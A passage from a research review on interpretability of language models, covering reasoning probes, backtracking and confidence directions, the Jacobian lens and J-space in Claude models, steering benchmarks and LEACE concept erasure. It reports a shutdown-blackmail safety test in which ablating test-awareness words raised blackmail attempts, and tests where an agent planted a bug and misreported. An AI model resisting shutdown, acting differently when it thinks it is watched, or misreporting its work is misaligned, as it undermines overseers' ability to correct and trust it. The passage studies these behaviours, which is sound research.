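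The clues conflict. Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, a page from a project whose code is hosted under Nabi's name, calls Qwen3-0.6B the "base model", which suggests the first possibility. But the GRPO training raised the GSM8K score only from 56.3% to 60.7%, and it would be surprising if such modest training changed activations as much as Nabi measured. The average of 0.45 therefore applies to two versions of a model, and may overstate the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

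In three of the four model families Hong and colleagues studied, the base and instruction-tuned versions separated the questions in much the same way at each layer. They take this as a sign that the direction forms before post-training. But they measured each version against its own direction, so the two versions could still use different directions.

### Features for reasoning text

To find a representation of reasoning as an activity, researchers often compare text in which a model works through a problem with text that gives a direct answer, then look for SAE features that are stronger on the first kind. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that this method is likely to find features for words such as "wait" and "but" instead, because SAE training favors few, weak features.

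Suppose an activation contains a cue for "wait" with strength 1, and the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 perpendicular directions with strength 0.1 each. Both parts have the same total energy, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the SAE has exactly the right directions and its penalty on total strength has a weight of c, the best strength for a component of size h is

max(0, h − c/2)

With c = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 components become zero. The SAE's description therefore includes only the cue word and omits the reasoning that was also in the activation. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and present it as a motivation for their experiments, since real SAE training is more complicated.

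They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature: it must activate on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and still activate when the reasoning is reworded. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they tested the 100 features that best separated text with reasoning from text without it. Inserting a few tokens strongly associated with a feature into text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these features. For each feature that the inserted tokens didn't activate, another language model wrote text without reasoning that did activate it and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No feature met all three conditions.

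This is strong evidence that responding to reasoning text is not enough to label one of these features "reasoning". It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because if a model represents reasoning through a combination of many features, as the theory assumes, a search for one feature that meets all the conditions will fail.

### Directions for backtracking

Another approach is to study a single step in reasoning, such as backtracking, in which a model abandons or rechecks its current line of work. Backtracking helps distinguish reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, from ordinary ones. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five models of each kind on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences and used a larger share of them to backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples.

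Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made from it, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They ran both models on text that the reasoning model had written and recorded activations 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked. They computed a steering vector from each model, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

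The base model thus contained a signal that could trigger backtracking, but it did not respond to that signal by backtracking. The vector had no significant projection onto the output vectors for words like "wait", so the signal doesn't simply make those words more probable. It was also a poor probe for backtracking, because it was active in much of the text and sometimes absent when the model did backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that it represents some more abstract concept, which they could not identify, and that it is only part of the mechanism.

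Confidence may be another part. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). In about 87% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer but repeated it several times before stopping. After each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. They used the difference between average activations at high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from proposals after which the model stopped and those after which it continued.

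In Olmo 3 32B, steering each way along the confidence direction moved the probability of a backtracking word over a range of 0.59. The second direction, built for stopping, moved it over a range of 0.56. But the stopping direction changed the model's stated confidence by only 1.1 points from one extreme to the other, while the confidence direction changed it by 4.7. The other two models showed the same asymmetry. When Cheng and colleagues steered towards confidence partway through a solution, the models proposed about four fewer answers on average and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. A direction built for another purpose can therefore control a reasoning behaviour without representing reasoning as such.

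### What do reasoning models learn?

If base models already contain the components of reasoning, further training may mainly teach them when to use each one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four by imitating another model's written solutions, and one with both.

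For each reasoning model, the researchers trained a very small SAE on the average activation of each sentence in its solutions. The SAE sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers then trained one steering vector per category in the base model. In the combined system, the base model generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, and the system steers the base model with the corresponding vector.

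The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that this system closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the reasoning models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Their results on GSM8K were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
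| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across three maths benchmarks, recovery averaged about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for those trained by imitation. In the first group, the system steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones lowered accuracy below the base model's, and choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

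Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation also gives it new ones. This fits the backtracking experiment, whose reasoning model had learned by imitation. For the pair of models in that experiment, recovery was close to zero or negative on all three benchmarks.

The word "already" may be too strong, however, because the researchers trained the steering vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. Shih and colleagues showed that a steering vector can produce the right output without reproducing the state a model would normally compute from. The random-vector control shows that the learned directions matter, but not that the base model uses them on its own. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that poor recovery after imitation could be due to a weakness in how they trained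 the vectors, and that their categories lean towards mathematics.

Even on the favourable reading, a base model learned any such mechanism from its training text. None of this evidence shows that backtracking or checking comes from attention, and a system could backtrack at the right moments without a separate representation of reasoning as a category.

### Philosophy and its theories

None of these experiments isolates a representation of philosophy, and one may make it harder to do so. Hong and colleagues counted humanities exam questions as memory and maths problems as reasoning. But some questions call for reasoning and use the vocabulary of the humanities, such as whether a promise to someone who has died is still binding. Testing where such a question falls along their direction would help to show whether the direction tracks reasoning or calculation.

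Some behavioural evidence concerns philosophical theories. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały asked seven language models how to make a world of sentient shapes just, according to either John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join this world's ruling council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. Rawls would ask what rules the shapes would choose if they didn't know how many angles they would have, while Nozick would ask whether the existing arrangement came about without violating anyone's rights.

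Asghari and Biały invented the scenario so that the models could not repeat a published answer, and graded the responses like student essays, for recall, application and reflection. One model showed a sophisticated grasp of the theories, while others gave confused or generic answers. The researchers suggest that models may contain something like maps of ideological concepts, but leave probing for them to future work. Many different internal mechanisms could produce a good answer. The prompt also supplies the framing by naming the philosopher, so the responses can't show whether a model would have treated the problem as a question of justice without being told.

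The persona experiments by Kozlowski and colleagues provide some evidence from inside a model, since political instructions changed how "liberal" related to "good". But the directions in those experiments concern political labels and moral judgements, and don't separate a theory of justice from the opinions its supporters tend to hold.

A probe for philosophical problems would face the same difficulty as a probe for reasoning, because philosophical questions have a distinctive vocabulary. An experimenter could vary the vocabulary and the task separately:

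| | Philosophical vocabulary | Everyday vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for philosophical argument | Does justice require equality? | Does a promise to someone who has died still bind? |
| Does not | In which year did Rawls publish *A Theory of Justice*? | How many seats does the lifeboat have? |

If the training examples came only from the top left and bottom right cells, the probe could succeed by detecting words like "justice". A probe for the class of problems has to group the questions by row, and should be much more accurate at this than a word count.

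The questions in the top row also lack an agreed answer and invite a long response, so the bottom row would need some open-ended questions that aren't philosophical, such as how to arrange the furniture in a small flat. To test for a particular theory, the experimenter would have to leave out the philosopher's name and the theory's technical terms. The test would also need Rawlsian and Nozickian arguments for the same conclusion, because otherwise the probe might detect support for redistribution instead of the theory behind it.

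The probe should also work on branches of philosophy it wasn't trained on. If a probe trained on ethics failed on questions about knowledge or personal identity, the model might represent moral problems as a class without grouping them with the rest of philosophy.

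## Do concept representations direct how a model works through a problem?

A model may have a direction that groups philosophical questions together, like the one that separates reasoning from recall, but that direction might not affect how the model answers them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) edited concept representations inside Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic, and checked whether the models' answers changed.

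The researchers drew on global workspace theory in neuroscience. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. People can usually put such information into words. The researchers therefore looked for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it wasn't about to say them, and tested whether other computations use them. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

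### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is a common way to inspect a middle layer. It multiplies the layer's activation by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies after the last layer, and gives a ranked list of words. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because it leaves out what the remaining layers would do to the activation. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of those remaining layers.

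A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each component of one vector changes when we slightly change each component of another. Here it relates the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t to the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages resembling training text:

J_ℓ = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

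They then applied the model's normalisation step and its unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, now or later.

Averaging favours directions that have a similar effect in many contexts. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one passage and by 1 in another, for an average of 2. A second direction raises it by 4 in the first passage and lowers it by 4 in the other, for an average of 0. The lens would detect only the first direction. It could therefore miss a direction whose effect reverses from one conversation to another, as the effect of steering did after the chakra conversation.

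Each row of W_U J_ℓ, called a J-lens vector, is a direction for one token. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so combinations of these vectors could produce almost any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. These components accounted for at most about 10% of the variation in activations.

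Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens gave few meaningful words in the first third of the model's layers, and in the last few layers it mostly gave the next word of the output. In between, it often gave words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### From spider to ant

One of these words was "spider", which appeared while the model processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. To test whether it had used "spider" to reach that answer, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model.

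The swap first expresses part of the activation as a combination of the two words' vectors. Suppose these are

v_spider = (1, 0, 0)

v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The first two components equal 3 × v_spider + 1 × v_ant. Exchanging the weights gives 1 × v_spider + 3 × v_ant, so the new activation is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third component, which neither vector can describe, stays the same. The activation's dot products with the two vectors were 3.6 for "spider" and 2.8 for "ant", and now they are the other way round. In general, if V has the source and target vectors as its columns, the new activation is

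h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the weights, and σ exchanges them.

When the researchers made this swap at every position in the prompt, across a range of layers, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They had not provided the number of legs an ant has, so later layers must have supplied it.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "ant" might contain a trace of "6", so that the swap inserts the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

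They repeated the test on 50 factual prompts that each needed an unstated intermediate step, choosing a replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model therefore often uses the representation to reach its answer, although the swap failed in the remaining trials.

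To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, the researchers also represented each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, subtracted the average over all the concepts, and divided the result into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically carried only 10% to 15% of the variance. Across 90 prompts, its effect was much larger than its size would suggest:

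| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. A direction built from average activations, as many in earlier experiments were, can therefore consist mainly of components with little direct influence on the answer.

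### One edit, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues used the same edit to replace a model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that an answer about the currency changed to the yuan. These results suggest that the model uses a shared representation of France for these questions. If it had a separate one for each, an edit that changed its answer about the capital might not have changed the others.

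The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The matching answer became the top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101, or 53%.

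Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The researchers offer two explanations for the failures with number words: the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the words. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence about any one kind of concept, and success with countries doesn't mean that a swap of "reason" would work.

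The trained weights' connections to these vectors partly explain the successes. In the middle layers, feed-forward networks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Certain attention heads also copied them between positions especially faithfully. To test these heads, the researchers added a vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. The model named the planted word in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied J-lens vectors best. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

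Attention makes this kind of copying possible, but the architecture doesn't specify which heads will do it or which concepts they will copy. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) likewise note that the initial architecture has no separate workspace and that the separation appears during training. They suggest that it arises because it is useful for flexible planning.

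### Computations that bypass the J-space

A concept can be present in the J-space without directing everything the model does with a text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. In one example, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the question that followed the passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
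| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers to match the new language in nearly every trial when the task required naming the language or reasoning from it. It had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a change of language. Yet the lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so its readouts, like a probe's, don't establish that the model is using a concept.

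The swap left the passage itself unedited, so the model could still have taken "Spanish" from it when continuing the text. A second experiment edited every position. In text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track line length to break lines correctly. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count in the forties to the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions. The same edit changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and the edit changed this to "S". The model evidently tracks line length in some other form and brings the number into the J-space when a question requires it.

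The researchers also removed the J-space's main contents by ablating the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Even with the most extensive ablation, scores for classifying sentiment, judging grammar, extracting answers from a passage and answering multiple-choice questions stayed close to normal. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5.

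The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can apparently replace some of what the J-space does, so a finding about what the model represents without writing it down may not apply when it writes a long chain of thought.

On ordinary text, the ablated model usually made the same predictions as before. Where its predictions changed, it often no longer recognised the kind of text it was processing. In one passage, the prediction depended on whether an imaging technique was discussed as a diagnostic tool or as physics. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its predictions became more generic. Recognising the kind of text is close to framing a problem, because it affects what the model treats as relevant.

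Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks "automatic" and the impaired ones "flexible", but the results don't always fit that division. For instance, performance fell on trivia questions without answer options, although many require only a single act of recall. The researchers accept that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space, so we can't assume that a model's choice of method depends on it.

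### Replacing a fact and changing the method

In the spider example, the model looked up an animal's number of legs both before and after the swap, and only the animal changed. Likewise, replacing France with China changed the country but not what was asked about it. Both experiments show that a representation supplies content to a method, which is different from choosing the method.

An arithmetic problem allows both kinds of edit. Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 answers 49, and the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. It also shows the word "doubled". The researchers swapped each of these for something else:

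| Swap | Calculation it implies | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Putting 63 in place of 21 gave a different answer from putting it in place of 42, so the model carried out the remaining steps rather than just pushing the new number towards the output. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed one of those steps, so representations in the J-space can specify an operation as well as a number.

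The answer alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of edit, because tripling 21 and replacing 42 with 63 both lead to 70. They would give different answers if the brackets added up to 22, because tripling would then give 73, while replacing the intermediate result with 63 would still give 70. However, even changing doubling to tripling still leaves an arithmetic problem.

The J-space also doesn't contain the whole method. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model adds them outside the J-space. When the researchers traced the calculation, most of the influence on the answer passed through components that they couldn't name using the lens.

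In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's strategy. They gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before replying with one letter. In the happy version, the lens showed words like "repeat" and the model chose A. In the sad version, it showed words like "switch" and the model chose B. Swapping the representations of these two sets of words reversed both choices.

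This is better evidence of control over a method, since "repeat" and "switch" are rules for choosing. But the prompt had already named both rules, so the model only had to select one. The history also ended in A, so repeating always meant A and switching always meant B, and the edit might have favoured a letter without changing the rule. Running the same swap on histories ending in B would settle this, because a model following "switch" should then choose A.

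The clearest change in how a model interprets its situation comes from a safety test of whether it attempts blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs its written reasoning described the scenario as a test. The researchers then ablated the vectors for these and related words, such as "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs that mentioned a test fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

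Some of the fall from 71% to 3% may have happened only because the model could no longer easily produce the words. The change in its behaviour is harder to explain this way. In the examples the researchers give, the model now treated the shutdown as a real threat and looked for ways to prevent it, so different facts had become relevant. It still declined to use blackmail in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so how it framed the situation affected its decision but did not determine it.

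### What the question brings in

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the task, rather than a representation, and observed which concepts appeared. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after one of two questions. The first asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the second asked what part of speech the next word would be. The lens showed "adjective" or a related word at three positions in the passage after the second question and at none after the first, even though the model answered the first with a suitable adjective. They found the same pattern for tense, dialect, tone and other properties.

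A question can determine which properties of a text the model makes available for naming and further reasoning. This resembles one part of framing, the selection of relevant facts, but here the representation results from the question. The experiment doesn't test whether adding "adjective" to the J-space would make the model approach the passage differently.

Instructions can also change the label in the J-space without changing other information about the text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Past-tense sentences produced the opposite pattern, with a strong response from the corresponding probe while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A similar separation might help explain the conversations in which a factuality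 probe reversed.

Post-training changes what the J-space holds while the model reads a prompt. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and their pain is gone. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model. In the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", as it did for a safe dose. The base model gave a similar reply but generally didn't represent the danger until its own turn. So post-training changed when the model represented the danger, and perhaps which facts were most prominent in its processing, but not necessarily the advice it gave.

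Concepts of this kind don't always affect the reply. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had rejected. "BUT" immediately became prominent in the lens, far more than in the base model. If "BUT" represented an objection, the model rarely expressed it. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option it had been given, and in 11% it stopped.

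### Training a reflection the model never writes

If a model reasons with concepts that it could put into words, teaching it what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 task prompts, let Haiku 4.5 begin each task, and cut it off partway. They then added a request to pause and reflect, followed by a reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They trained the model only on the reflection, not on its work on the task.

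The researchers tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead, and the model had to write a progress report. Another 100 scenarios gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another language model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest):

| Test | Original model | After training | Original, words ablated | Trained, words ablated |
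|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Role with hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens before the model began its reply. The last two columns show the results of ablating these and similar words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second. In the first test, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, while the original model's score stayed the same. The second result is weaker because the trained model's score rose by 0.18 but the original model's also rose by 0.10, so more than half of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of removing those words.

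The training changed what the model treated as relevant in the same prompt. The model became more likely to admit that the bug was planted, and more likely to refuse hidden instructions and tell the user about them. Of all the experiments, this comes closest to showing that a lasting change in a model's concepts can alter how it approaches a task. The concepts came from training on written principles, and the architecture stayed the same. But the tests measured honesty in the reply, so they don't establish that the model would solve an ordinary problem differently, or that similar training could teach it to treat a problem as philosophical.

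### Single words and one developer's models

The lens can only identify single-token concepts. It can show "prompt" and "injection" but not "prompt injection", and a framing such as "decide which passengers have the strongest claim" is even less likely to match one token. Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method by averaging activations from just before a model would say a word of several tokens. This let them replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes gave the final answer too early instead of the intermediate concept, and researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance.

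A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate, so "reason rules passion" and "passion rules reason" would produce the same list. The researchers couldn't make sense of some readouts, and they don't know whether the lack of meaningful words in early layers reflects the model itself or a weakness of the lens.

The J-space appears to hold few unrelated ideas at once. As the model read a list of random words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Dozens of related words could be present at once, but they seemed to represent their shared category. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space's contents may be best seen as a single context or state of mind. A representation of the kind of problem the model is working on would fit that description. They also point out that the J-space differs from the human workspace, for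 example in having no dedicated units and no activity that sustains itself by looping back through the same circuits.

In an early draft, they objected that the researchers hadn't shown that entry into the workspace was all-or-nothing. A later experiment addressed this by blending the embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, they settled on one country or the other. The experiment tested only country names, so it is unknown whether a model settles on one framing of an ambiguous problem in the same way.

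Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own Claude models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects the invited responses, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so those findings are less likely to be peculiar to Claude. But a partial replication on one model can't establish how they vary with size or architecture. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether smaller models have a comparable J-space or when it forms during training.

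Anthropic has also released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, so outside researchers could try it on the lifeboat problem. They could check whether words like "capacity" or "fairness" appear as a model reads the problem, swap them without changing the prompt, and see whether loading speed still affects the model's plan.

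## Can a concept be changed by editing or further training?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model changed its answer to one prompt, but the model's weights stayed the same. Researchers have four main ways to make a broader or more lasting change:

| Method | What it alters | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, by adding a vector | As long as the model runs with the vector |
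| Linear erasure | Activations, by removing what a linear probe could learn to read | As long as the model runs with the eraser |
| Weight editing | A few matrices, by a calculated amount | Until someone changes those weights again |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, by further training | Until someone changes those weights again |

All four can affect more than the intended concept. If the side effects are large, a changed answer is weak evidence that the concept has changed.

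### How well does steering work?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

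score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A reply full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores nothing if it ignores the question. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
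|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A word count scored 0.914 for detection, so most of the probe's success at detection required little more than vocabulary. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

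The poor result for SAEs may partly reflect bad labels. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and Wu and colleagues say these descriptions often concern single tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

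That rebuts the claim that SAE features steer badly in general. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after discarding rare tags and features with little effect on the output. Someone who wants to steer "reason" needs a good feature for that particular concept, which may not exist. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

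Steering can fail when prompts change, and its effectiveness varies between models, according to earlier findings summarised in *SteerCheck* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more likely to succeed when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in nearly the same direction as their average. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average difference is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity falls to 0.32, so a vector built from that average describes neither pair well.

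Abstract words may be harder to change, because different prompts moved them in more varied directions than they moved concrete words. A long conversation can also reverse a vector's effect, as the chakra experiment showed.

### One vector, dozens of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and detecting harmful intent, and tried to steer each one in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, 15 to 20 behaviours didn't respond reliably to the vectors meant to steer them. For the rest, the researchers varied the strength of the vector and had a separate model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

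Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

Most of the side effects followed a few patterns. One, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A vector meant to make a model more philosophical could therefore mostly make it wordier, and a judge might mistake the extra length for deeper thought.

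Comparing steering vectors in advance predicts their side effects poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict both effects in these pairs. It accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

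Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector would change as it passed through later layers, then applying a probe for the other behaviour. In 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged as major, this method correctly predicted whether the side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Concept erasure tries to remove information about a concept instead of adding a vector. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept from activations if their average is the same whether or not the concept is present.

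The proof uses the fact that a linear prediction for an average activation equals the average of the individual predictions. Training usually minimises a convex loss L, such as cross-entropy, for which the average loss is never lower than the loss of the average prediction. For a predictor b + w · x and a class z with mean μ_z, this gives

average of L(b + w · x, z) ≥ average of L(b + w · μ_z, z)

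If every class has the same mean μ, the prediction on the right is b + w · μ for every example. No linear predictor can therefore achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction made without the activation.

LEACE makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d × [a · (x − μ)] / (a · d), with a = Σ⁻¹d

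Here d is the difference between the two class means, μ is the mean of all the activations and Σ is their covariance. In the earlier example with puzzles and recall questions, d is (3, 1), μ is (3.5, 1.5) and a works out as (1, 1). For puzzle A, at (4, 3), a · (x − μ) is 2 and a · d is 4, so LEACE subtracts half of (3, 1):

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A | (4, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) |
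| Puzzle B | (6, 1) | (4.5, 0.5) |
| Recall question A | (1, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Recall question B | (3, 0) | (4.5, 0.5) |

The puzzles now have the same activations as the recall questions, but the difference between A and B remains. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply removing a steering direction is a special case of this method, in which the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction.

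Real groups rarely coincide so exactly, and groups with equal means can still be distinguishable. Suppose three puzzles score 1, 1 and −2 along a direction, while three recall questions all score 0. Both averages are 0, yet a threshold of 0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. The theorem still holds, because it concerns convex losses rather than the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on how examples rank.

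The model's own layers aren't linear either. If puzzles score −1 or 1 and recall questions score 0, the means are equal, but a feed-forward network can compute

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

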